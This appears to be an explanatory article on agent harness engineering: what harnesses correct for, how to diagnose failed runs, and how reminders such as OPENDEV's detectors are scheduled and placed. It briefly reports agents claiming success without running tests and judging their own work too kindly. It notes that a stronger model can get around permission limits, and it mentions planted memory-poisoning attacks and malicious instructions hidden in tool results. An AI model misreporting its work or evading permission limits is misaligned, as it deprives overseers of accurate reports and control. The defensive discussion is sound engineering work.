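# Correcting model weaknesses in the agent harness: reminders, checks and recovery steps, and whether better models need fewer of them

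## What an agent harness is and what it corrects for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. On its own, a language model only turns input into text. It cannot open a file, run a program or carry anything over from one request to the next. The harness is the software around the model that does these things. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, selects the text that the model reads and determines when the loop ends. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known harnesses for writing and editing software.

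The choice of harness can change a model's score considerably. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent only one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

Many engineers call an agent harness a "scaffold", and "harness" has an older meaning in testing. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act, from an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against test tasks.

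### One small task, turn by turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex through a request to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. Before the model receives the request, the harness assembles a much longer text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the instructions that apply to every task, and descriptions of the tools the model may request. The harness then adds the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user keeps on file, and the name of the current folder. It puts the user's one-sentence request at the end.

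The harness sends all of this to the model, which produces some reasoning and a structured request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the output to the text it sent before, and sends the whole thing again. Now that the input includes the file's contents, the model can request an edit, and the harness makes the edit and appends the result. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, in this case a note that it has added the diagram. The harness treats that message as the end of the turn and returns control to the user. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the harness appends the complaint to everything so far and the loop starts again.

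The model keeps no memory between these calls, so the only record it has of earlier steps is what the harness includes in each request. Codex sends the full history every time, and the model can refer back to the README only because its text is sent again. Trivedy points out that ordinary chat works the same way, with a program that stores the messages and sends them all back with each new one.

The harness eventually has to leave things out. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each one lengthens the text. Recall can worsen well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in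 a model's ability to recall information accurately as the number of tokens grows. This happens partly because these models relate every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, which stretches the model's capacity to track them. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and it is milder in some models than in others.

Engineers can see what happened in a run by reading its trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The trace can contain more than the model had in its context at any given moment. For example, if the harness has replaced the first hour of work with a summary, the trace may still contain the details of that hour, but the model has only the summary of it.

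According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary Claude Code session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A model that wrongly concludes it has finished will therefore end the job unless the harness applies a further test.

### Parts that enable, correct and restrict

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agent harnesses, ten of them mainly for programming, and found the same seven subsystems in nearly all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add extensions. The smallest harness, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command line. Its developers still report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs and requests, in the same range as those of systems a thousand times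 its size. This suggests that an agent can complete tasks with a small harness, though the comparison is loose because the scores are self-reported and involve different models and dates.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop, tools that can change something outside the model, context selected according to its content, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. Read strictly, the context condition would exclude mini-SWE-agent as a harness, because it sends its whole history back unedited.

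Whether a better model would still need a part of the harness depends on what the part is for. Its subsystem only shows where it sits in the software, so this section groups parts by purpose, into three kinds.

Enabling parts carry out actions such as writing a file or running a command, which no model can do alone because its output is only text. Corrective parts exist because the model does something badly or unreliably. Examples are a message that restates the goal halfway through a run and a second model call that reviews the work of the first. Restrictive parts, such as a permission rule or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), limit what the agent may do, however capable it is. De Macedo identifies restrictive parts by asking whether a part limits the agent or helps it. One can sort the helpful parts into enabling and corrective by asking whether a flawless model would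 still need them. Such a model would still need a way to run code, but not a reminder of its instructions.

Many parts of a harness fit more than one of these categories, and automated tests are the most common example. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) classes tests as "sensors", which observe what the agent has done and help it correct itself. Tests enable when a model asks to run them to find out how the program behaves. They correct when the harness runs them unasked because the model tends to report success without checking. They restrict when a failing test blocks a merge into the shared code, a rule that software teams applied to human programmers long before agents existed. A better model might make the unasked run unnecessary, but it gives a team no reason to drop the merge rule. The labels therefore describe how a part is used, and one piece of software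 can have several.

Plan mode lets an agent draw up a plan but not edit anything. In the coding agent Amp, at least, this restriction made up for models' failure to follow instructions reliably. Bowne-Anderson reports, in an essay O'Reilly republished from his newsletter, that Amp's developers removed plan mode once models reliably obeyed a simple instruction to plan without editing. Claude Code and Codex have kept their plan modes.

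Summarising old conversation is mostly enabling, because any finite context window eventually fills up. If a harness clears the window because a particular model starts to rush as it fills, that step is corrective.

Credentials are a harder case. Giving an agent a password or access token with narrow permissions restricts the agent and also protects against an attacker who has planted misleading text for it to read. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that narrow permissions still assume there are things Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. Anthropic's engineers instead put the tokens where code that the model generates cannot reach them. When the assumption behind a reminder is outdated, the reminder wastes a little money and space in the context window, but when the assumption behind a permission limit is outdated, a stronger model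 can get around the limit.

### The weaknesses behind the corrective parts

Corrective parts accumulate through a simple habit. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes it roughly so: whenever an agent makes a mistake, engineer a solution so that it never makes that mistake again. A harness that grows like this gains a part with each failure, and the habit includes no step for taking one out. Five weaknesses account for a large share of these additions:

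- The model follows its early instructions less closely as a run grows longer.
- It loses track of what it has done and what remains, especially when the work stretches over several context windows.
- It stops before the work is done, often with a report of success.
- It repeats an approach that has already failed, or keeps revising without making progress.
- It judges its own work too kindly, and Anthropic found this especially marked in design, where agents confidently praised work that a person would call mediocre.

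These weaknesses overlap in practice. An agent that overrates its work also tends to stop too soon, and one that has lost its record of past attempts is likely to repeat them. A fix for one weakness can therefore hide or relieve another, which makes it harder to tell what any single part of the harness contributes.

### From hand-built loops to runs of several hours

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) traces the agent loop to October 2022, before the software that runs it was called a harness. The loop began with ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning, acting and observing. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI turned the loop into software and gave models full autonomy, but the models of the time were not reliable enough for it. McAteer calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only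 about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole job. An agent that catches and repairs its mistakes can do better, and much of the corrective software built since then has aimed to help agents do this.

In 2023 and 2024, products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot mostly kept a person in charge of each step. Meanwhile, researchers worked on the models' tools. SWE-agent, for example, gave models special commands for viewing and editing files. The first version of Devin, an early attempt at an autonomous programmer, succeeded on about 15% of tasks when the research group Answer.AI tested it. The failure rates of these early systems are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

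Claude Code came out in February 2025. It gave the model a command line and direct access to files, and replaced approval of every change with permission rules. McAteer credits its success to timing, because models had by then become reliable enough to use the freedom. Around the end of 2025, many engineers noticed another jump in how well agents worked. Its cause is unclear. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, as saying that the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed at about the same time.

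The phrase "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues. By then, agents could run for several hours. Anthropic described one run that spring in which a group of agents built a music production program from a one-line request in about four hours, for $124. The agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two of those hours.

### Whether the corrections expire

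Anthropic writes in *Scaling Managed Agents* that "harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", and that those assumptions can go stale as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so engineers had the harness clear the window and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early in the same harness, so the resets were "dead weight". Bowne-Anderson calls this pattern of models taking over the abilities of their harnesses the "Kirby effect".

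An earlier post from Anthropic extends the claim to every component of a harness, which is too broad to be useful. A command-line tool encodes the assumption that a model cannot run commands by itself, and no amount of training will make that assumption out of date. The claim is useful for corrective parts, but the story of the resets is only one company's account of one part and two of its own models, with no figures.

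The same earlier post also argues for the opposing view, that the range of interesting harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. Better models bring harder tasks within reach, and correction becomes useful again at the edge of what a model can do. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an evaluator (a separate agent that judges another agent's work) became needless overhead on tasks the model already handled well alone, but it still caught real gaps in more ambitious ones. Trivedy likewise expects models to absorb some planning and self-checking, but still thinks that good tools, lasting storage and verification will make any model more efficient. A handbook from the AI company Modular says that a stronger model may make fewer mistakes but does not replace control flow, permissions or verification. The disagreement is about verification, since permissions were never meant to make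 up for a lack of skill.

Both views could be right, because they concern different things. The claim about stale assumptions concerns one part of a harness on one kind of task. Engineers can test it by keeping the task the same, changing the model, and measuring what happens when they remove the part. The opposing view concerns what people build when they give agents harder work. A harness could lose every corrective part it had in 2024 and be just as large in 2026, so counting its parts would not show whether better models need fewer corrections.

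## Finding out which failures need correcting

A reminder, check or recovery step is worth building only if the failure it addresses is common and the model is the cause. An engineer who fixes each mistake as it appears, the habit Osmani describes, checks neither condition. A more careful method is to collect a batch of traces from realistic tasks and find the first step that went wrong in each failed run. The engineer then groups the failures by cause, counts each group and starts with the most common.

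A diagnosis should go back to the first wrong step, because the visible failure often comes much later. Suppose a trace shows that the harness shortened a long test report at step 12 and cut out the line about a failed test. The agent worked from that incomplete report for 28 steps, then announced at step 40 that all the tests passed. The right remedy is to change how the harness shortens reports, but someone who looked only at step 40 might add a check before the agent finishes instead. Knowing where the error occurred also helps with the repair. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, cites earlier findings that models have difficulty correcting their own errors without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they are given its location.

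A single failed run may just be bad luck, since models choose their words partly at random. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on tasks that the same model, in the same harness, sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A pass shows that the agent can do the task and gives the engineer a run to compare with the failure. The paper's system, RiseHarness, compares the two runs and records what the harness should have done and when. It then checks whether the harness had the information to do this and whether it had already done so, since repeating a warning that the model ignored is unlikely to help.

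RiseHarness ranks causes of failure first by how many tasks they affect, then by how many runs. Before changing anything, it also reads the traces of tasks that always succeed, to check whether the change would disrupt them. The method ignores tasks the agent never passes, so it could miss a serious harness fault, such as a missing tool, that makes a task fail every time.

### An illustration with 50 failed runs

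In an invented example, a team runs its coding agent several times on each of 40 tasks, and 50 runs fail. The team reads the traces and sorts the failed runs by what happened at the first wrong step.

| First thing that went wrong | Failed runs | Different tasks | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness cut the failing test out of a long output | 14 | 9 | Harness |
| The agent finished without running the tests | 12 | 11 | Model |
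| An edit changed the wrong part of a file | 9 | 7 | Harness |
| The agent dropped an instruction from the first message | 7 | 6 | Model |
| The agent kept repeating a command that had failed | 5 | 1 | Model, probably |
| The instructions had two reasonable readings | 3 | 2 | Task |

Nearly half of these failures (23 of 50) come from the harness, and no reminder or reviewer would address their cause. Cut-off output accounts for the most runs, but untested work affects more tasks, so the team has good reason to deal with both early. The five runs with a repeated command all come from one task, which the team should look at before it builds a general loop detector.

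Fixing the cut-off output will probably not turn all 14 failures into passes, because some of those runs would have failed later anyway. The team has to rerun the tasks after each fix and recount the failures.

### Telling a weak model from a faulty harness

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent-execution gap" for a mismatch between what the model intends and what the harness carries out. There is also a gap when the harness gives the model a wrong or incomplete account of what happened. An engineer reading a trace can therefore check whether the harness did what the model intended and reported the result accurately. If it failed at either, the harness needs repair before anyone attributes the failure to the model.

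File editing shows how this goes wrong. Many harnesses let a model edit a file by supplying some old text and the new text to replace it. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes three common faults in such tools:

- The old text appears in several places, and the harness changes all of them when the model meant only one.
- The model supplies a fragment of a line, which also matches part of a comment or some unrelated code.
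- The edit works, but the harness replies only that it succeeded, so the model cannot tell what changed.

Amazon's own harness rejects the first two kinds of request and asks for more surrounding text. After a successful edit, it returns a list of the lines added and removed. That list alone would reveal a bad edit only after it was made, and the agent would then need extra steps to repair it, which would further clutter its context. For long command output, the harness cuts the middle and keeps the beginning and the end, where the result usually is.

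With this harness, Gupta and colleagues matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. The harness also has prompts and tools fitted to each model family, so the result does not show how much any one repair contributed.

Mistakes caused by an unfamiliar edit format can also look like a model weakness. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, an account of the coding product Cursor, Heule and Katz report that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace strings of text. Either model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes. If errors cluster around one tool and disappear when the model gets a different format, changing the tool is the better fix.

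The agent's ordinary trace records only what the model requested and received, so it may not show that a command never ran or that the harness dropped some of the output. Wang and colleagues also record the harness's own function calls, with their inputs, results and errors, and align this record with the agent's trace.

Cursor's engineers sort tool errors as they occur, treating any error of unknown type as a bug in the harness and grouping the expected ones by cause, such as invalid arguments from the model or an outage at a supplier. The cause is sometimes unclear. A search may time out because the search tool is slow or because the model wrote a poor query for a huge codebase. Cursor therefore records a baseline error rate for each tool and each model, and investigates when the rate rises well above it. Heule and Katz report that one concentrated effort cut unexpected tool errors by a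 factor of about ten.

Some failures come from the task or its grading rather than the model. If repeated runs split between two sensible readings of the same request, the request is ambiguous, and a stronger model would still have to guess. Grading can also reject correct work. Amazon Science names two tasks in SWE-bench Verified that fail even with flawless code because the test environment is set up inconsistently. A team that tuned its harness to pass them would not be correcting a model weakness.

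### How agents forget

An agent that breaks an early instruction may no longer have that instruction in its context, or may have it and fail to act on it. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, studied the first case by showing a coding agent ten facts once, deleting the file they came from, and forcing the harness to summarize the conversation 108 times. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. This was a harsh test because the facts were details such as a rollback deadline, while most of the agent's work was auditing files. In Saha's main experiment, all twelve runs went through at least one summary and still passed their tests.

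An agent may not look up the facts stored for it. In one of Saha's runs, the agent had instructions to use a memory tool that already held four useful notes, but it never called the tool in 114 turns. This was a single run with one model, in a study of a memory system that Saha designed.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second case, where the information is still there. A user might mention early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. Much later, the user says "I've arrived", and the model should bring up the cello without being asked. Psychologists call this prospective memory. For comparison, the benchmark also includes a direct question about where the cello is, after the same conversation. GPT-4o answered the direct question correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It spoke up unprompted over 90% of the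 time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest.

A model can pass a recall test and still fail to act on what it recalls. For example, an agent might correctly answer "what was the rule about releases?" but not follow the rule when a release comes up. A better test is to put the rule and the triggering event next to each other in a short prompt. TriggerBench used this test to check that its cases were solvable. If the model acts correctly there but not in the full run, the problem is probably the distance between the rule and the event rather than the rule's wording.

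Wording has a large effect, however. On cases about keeping track of changes, such as the cello, GPT-4.1 warned the user 57% of the time in the standard conversations, and every time when the user explicitly asked for a warning. At 40,000 tokens, the request raised the rate from 32% to 81%. Rules also lost much less of their effect in long conversations when they shared words with the situation they applied to. An instruction such as "before any release, check the changelog" is therefore likely to stay effective longer than a passing remark that the changelog matters.

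The newest model in the test, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, missed far fewer problems in long conversations. At 40,000 tokens, it still raised the problem in 93% of the standard cases, compared with 51% for GPT-4.1. But it also raised problems that the user had already dealt with. In the shorter conversations, it correctly did not mention them only 44% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1. For a model like this, more reminders could add to the false alarms. The benchmark uses conversations, not agents working with tools, so its percentages may not apply to agents.

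Users also change their minds, and an agent may then follow an outdated instruction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called IntentFlux, which turns automatically graded tasks into conversations where the user replaces some details and withdraws some requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. Across 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information.

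Those conversations also grew from about 13 turns to 37, but the extra length explains little of the fall. On a fixed set of 125 tasks, the researchers wrote conversations of equal length in which the user gave the final request at the start and then changed nothing. Models scored 0.734 on these, compared with 0.778 with a single message and 0.469 when the user changed their mind. In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks done fully right fell by 34 to 45 percentage points for each of the eight models in the main comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

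The researchers then had a separate model keep a list of the requirements still in force and gave that list to the agent, which raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the single-message score of 0.778. Keeping track of the current request is therefore only part of the difficulty. The old conversation was still in the context and probably continued to mislead the agent even when it had the right list. Ordinary summarizing helped little or not at all, as two harnesses that compress old conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can preserve an outdated requirement along with its replacement.

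There is less evidence on agents that act as they go. In a simulated environment with working tools, one model's partial-credit score fell by 0.103 when the user never restated the final request, but the share of tasks it completed fully did not change.

### Errors that lead to further errors

A mistake stays in the agent's context, where it can affect everything that follows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

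Models made more new errors when their history contained more planted errors. Larger models coped better with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Letting the models reason before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns also helped models without reasoning, though this task suits deletion unusually well because only the latest total matters. Asking models to recheck their own totals had mixed results.

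The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that failures resembled this pattern in about 20% of cases on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These are rough judgments about runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and they do not prove that the early errors caused the later ones.

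*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in tasks that arrive piece by piece. The researchers split complete instructions, such as a school math problem, into short facts that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance dropped by an average of 39%. Performance was close to that on the original instructions when the same pieces arrived in a single message, so the splitting had not lost information. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it.

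Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. This is another reason to run each task several times before deciding what caused a failure.

Reasoning did not help here, as the two reasoning models in the study declined about as much as the rest. This may not conflict with the results on running totals, where each turn contained everything the model needed for the next step, so it could ignore its old answers. In the split-up tasks, the model had to combine facts from many turns and abandon its own early guesses.

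Newer models have improved a little. When Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop in accuracy was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, to see how much of the damage came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

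The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements made no difference. That figure probably overstates the effect of bad replies, because each conversation got about six new attempts and some would have gone better by chance. However, a check on one model, Qwen3-14B, found gains beyond those from retrying alone. The results suggest that a few bad replies cause much of the harm, and that clearing the whole history removes more than necessary.

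### Choosing the cheapest remedy

It makes sense to try remedies roughly in order of how much overhead they add, provided the one with less overhead addresses the cause. Repairing a tool usually adds the least over time, because it improves every run and gives the model little or nothing extra to read. Rewording an instruction adds nearly as little. A reminder takes up context each time it appears and may interfere with the work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserted blocks of text disrupted a counter the model was keeping far more than they disrupted its handling of the current step. A check requires an extra test run or model call, and a recovery step may throw away work.

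| What the traces show | Cheapest remedy likely to work |
|---|---|
| Edits change the wrong text, or the harness hides important output | Fix the tool: reject unclear edits, show what changed, and keep the start and end of long output |
| Errors cluster around one tool or edit format | Fix the tool: describe it better, or use the format the model learned in training |
| Repeated runs follow different sensible readings of the request | Reword the prompt: state which reading is right |
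| The model misses a rule that the prompt only implies | Reword the prompt: state the rule and the situation it applies to |
| The model can repeat a rule but does not act on it late in a run | Add a reminder when that situation arises |
| A needed fact disappears when the harness summarizes the conversation | Add a reminder: store the fact outside the conversation and insert it again after each summary |
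| The agent follows a requirement that the user has withdrawn | Add a reminder that lists the current requirements, though this may fix only part of the problem |
| The agent reports success without testing its work | Add a check that runs the tests before the agent can finish |
| The agent repeats a failed approach or builds on its own mistakes | Add a recovery step: return to the point before the first error, or start again from a short written summary |
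| Correct work fails the grading | Fix the grading and leave the harness alone |

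## Reminding the agent of its instructions and progress

A reminder is a short message that the harness inserts during a run to restate an instruction, a goal or the state of the work. It suits a model that can repeat a rule when asked but does not follow it late in a run.

The simplest reminder adds a fixed sentence, such as "run the tests before you finish", after every five model calls. Even for this, the developer has to choose what triggers the reminder, what it says, where it goes in the context, and whether it appears as a user or system message. The developer also has to limit how often it repeats and decide when it expires.

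### How OPENDEV detects the moment for a reminder

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the reminders in OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent. Bui found that agents consistently began to neglect the system prompt in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first, then stop after about 20 calls, although the instruction was still in its context. Bui's explanation is that the system prompt is at the start of the context and the model attends mostly to recent messages. OPENDEV therefore adds one short message just before the decision that is likely to go wrong. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste space on rules that do not matter at that moment.

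After each iteration of the loop, eight detectors examine the conversation for particular events.

| What the detector finds | What the reminder does |
|---|---|
| A tool call failed and the agent did not retry | Gives advice for that type of error |
| The agent has read files or searched five or more times in a row | Tells it to stop exploring and act |
| The agent tries again to do something the user refused | Tells it not to |
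| The agent tries to finish with tasks still open | Lists the open tasks |
| The agent keeps working after completing every task | Tells it to wrap up |
| The user approved a plan but the agent has not acted on it | Restates the plan and its tasks |
| A helper agent returned results that the main agent has not used | Asks it to combine the results |
| The agent finished with an empty message | Asks for a short summary of the outcome |

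A single text file holds the wording of the short reminders, so developers can edit it without changing the code. When a detector fires, the harness looks up the matching text, fills in details such as the list of open tasks, and checks that the reminder has not reached its limit. It then appends the text to the conversation and calls the model again.

Suppose an agent has completed four of its five tasks and sends a closing message. The message contains no tool request, so the harness would normally end the turn. Instead, the harness finds the open task and appends a reminder that names the task. If the agent tries to stop again, the harness reminds it a second time. On the third attempt, the harness lets it stop.

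Reminders about errors can fire at most three times for each series of errors, and several others only once per run. Bui added these limits because, in an earlier version, some reminders fired on every iteration and the agent got stuck responding to them. OPENDEV also replaced the general "try again" message it had used for all errors with specific advice for six types of error. For example, if an edit fails because the file no longer matches what the agent remembers, OPENDEV now reminds it to reread the file before retrying. Bui reports that the more specific advice substantially improved recovery.

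OPENDEV sends reminders as user messages. In early experiments, Bui sent them as system messages and found that the model complied less often. Bui explains that a model treats a recent user message as something that needs a response, but pays less attention to one more system message. However, Bui gives no compliance rates and acknowledges that the paper lacks a systematic quantitative evaluation. Elsewhere in the paper, Bui describes sending error advice as a system message, so it is unclear how consistently OPENDEV uses user messages for reminders.

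### Schedules and expiry

A detector works only for events that a developer has anticipated. A fixed schedule does not require anticipating events, but it sends many reminders that the agent does not need. Vectara's *Reminders*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, describes a schedule that lets developers set how many events to skip at the start and how often to fire after that. For crucial rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping the first four to eight events and then firing on every third to fifth. With settings of six and four, the reminder fires on events 7, 11, 15 and so on, or nine times in the first 40 events rather than on every one.

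Vectara restarts this schedule whenever the platform compacts the conversation by replacing its earlier part with a summary. Restarting makes sense for a rule in the system prompt, because the harness still sends that prompt in full and the conversation after it is now short. It would work badly for a fact that appeared only in the conversation, because the summary may have dropped the fact and the reminder would not return for several more turns.

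Developers can also combine a schedule with a condition. In Pydantic's *System Reminders*, part of a Python toolkit for building agents, they can set a reminder to appear on every tenth model request, for example, but only if a chosen condition is true. They can also limit how many times it appears.

By default, a Pydantic reminder expires after one request. This suits a prompt about the next action or a value that keeps changing, such as the remaining budget, because old values would otherwise pile up in the context. A developer can instead make a reminder permanent, but each firing then adds another copy, so a reminder that fires every 10 requests leaves six copies after 60. Another setting skips the reminder while an identical copy is still visible and adds it again if compaction removes that copy.

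A reminder that expires after one request has no effect until it is sent again, so Pydantic recommends putting any rule that applies at every step in the agent's standing instructions and using reminders only to reinforce it. Vectara says a 30-token reminder is useful, but a 300-token one probably belongs in the system prompt.

### User messages and system messages

Bui's experience favors user messages, but a rule that has to hold even when the user asks for something else should go in a system message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the company that runs the application, and that the system message takes precedence if the two conflict.

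Bui wanted the model to notice the reminder, while Anthropic's advice concerns which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict. Anthropic's documentation also covers newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which may not show the difference in compliance that Bui saw.

Giving a model-written reminder the operator's authority is risky because a mistake in it would have the same authority as the developer's rules. Pydantic has an optional feature in which a second model reads a condensed record of the run and writes a short note to keep the agent on task. The harness delivers this note as a user message, with a fixed introduction saying that a model wrote it and that it ranks below the developer's instructions and the user's request.

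Where the harness places a message can also matter. Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and these models may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool result. This is a problem when the harness uses such a message to pass on something the user typed while the agent was working. For these two models, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in the same user message as the tool results, and to keep the harness's own reminders in a separate system message after that message.

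### Why harnesses append reminders

Adding the reminder to the system prompt, where the other instructions are, would raise costs. A harness sends the whole conversation with every request, and providers make this cheaper with prompt caching, which reuses the work already done on text from a previous request. Anthropic's interface can reuse that work only up to the first difference between the new request and an earlier one. The request begins with the tool descriptions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages, so if one sentence of the system prompt changes, Anthropic has to process the rest of the system prompt and every message again.

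According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a cached input token costs 10% of the base price. The table below compares the cost of one request with a 100,000-token conversation and a 60-token reminder. It treats the tool descriptions as negligible and leaves out the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache.

| | Tokens at 10% of the price | Tokens at full price | Cost in full-price tokens |
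|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Reminder at the end | 100,000 | 60 | 10,060 |
| Reminder in the system prompt | 0 | 100,060 | 100,060 |

Putting the reminder at the end of the request adds 0.6% to the cost, while putting it in the system prompt makes the request about ten times as expensive. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the request would cost about 5 cents the first way and 50 cents the second.

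The difference remains large over a whole run. Suppose the agent makes 50 more requests, the conversation stays at about 100,000 tokens, and the harness adds a permanent reminder every five requests. Reading the conversation from the cache costs the equivalent of 500,000 full-price tokens. The ten reminders add 600 when they first appear and about 1,350 when later requests read them again. Together, that increases the cost by less than 0.4%. Editing the system prompt ten times instead would add about 900,000 and nearly triple the cost.

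Deleting an old reminder also breaks the cache from that point on. Anthropic therefore offers system messages that apply for only one turn. The harness keeps sending the old message in the history, so the text still matches the cache, but the model no longer sees the message and Anthropic does not charge for it. Claude Code also preserves the cache by appending plan mode instructions and file-change notices to the conversation.

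With caching on, the price of tokens is rarely a good reason to leave out a short reminder. The reminder's effect on the agent's behavior matters more.

### Reminders about the state of the work

Some reminders describe the state of the task instead of repeating a rule. OPENDEV, for example, lists the open tasks and, when a user resumes an old session, points the agent to the plan file it was working from. A reminder in Pydantic directs the model back to the user's first request and asks it to check that its next action serves that request. This needs no extra model call, because the request is normally still in the conversation.

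Reminders about state can also give the model new information, such as that the user edited a file while the agent was working or that the token budget is running low. These notices are enabling parts of the harness rather than corrective ones. Even a flawless model cannot know that a file changed on disk unless that information is in its context, so better models will still need such notices.

A harness can keep a record of progress in a file, but the agent may not read it. Saha mentions a heavy user of a coding agent whose conversations went through 59 compactions in 26 days. To preserve what the agent had learned, the user built a three-level collection of files, wrote standing orders for the agent, and set up a program to watch for compactions. According to Saha, the system worked only because the user kept enforcing it by hand.

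### Memories that appear when they are relevant

Saha's alternative is for the harness to deliver a stored note when the agent reaches the situation the note is about. One of Saha's examples is the rule that a catch-all route (a website's fallback for unrecognized addresses) must stay last in its file. The rule is useful when the agent opens that file and irrelevant most of the rest of the time. Each note therefore has one or more cues, of five types:

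- Path: the agent touches a particular file or folder.
- Symbol: the agent refers to a named piece of code, such as a function.
- Meaning: the current work is similar enough to the text of the note.
- Event: the harness reaches a fixed point, such as the start of a session, an edit or a compaction.
- Time: a chosen date has passed, or enough time has gone by since the note last appeared.

A developer can have a note delivered only when several cues are present together, or when any one of them is. The harness checks the cues with ordinary code, so the model receives notes without having to look them up. The harness records each delivery and does not repeat the note in that session until the next compaction, which may remove the note from the context. It labels each note as written by an earlier AI session and not endorsed by any person. If the file has changed since an agent wrote the note,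 the harness adds a warning.

In two test runs, the agent received a note about a file when it first touched it, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. The harness checked its cues for delivering notes 40 times in the first run and 35 in the second, and never delivered a note at the wrong time. A separate list of notes at the start of each run had room for only three of the four stored notes, so the agent had to work out the fourth from the code.

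Saha also repeated the test in which ten facts disappeared when the harness summarized the conversation. This time the harness delivered the facts again after each of 138 compactions, and all ten arrived every time. The final summary contained none of them, so the agent would have lost them without this redelivery. These figures measure only delivery, and a model can still ignore a fact in its context.

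Automatic delivery also creates a security risk. Saha cites research in which attackers planted a false memory that stayed dormant until its cue appeared. Simple filters were not enough to stop the attack.

### Whether reminders help

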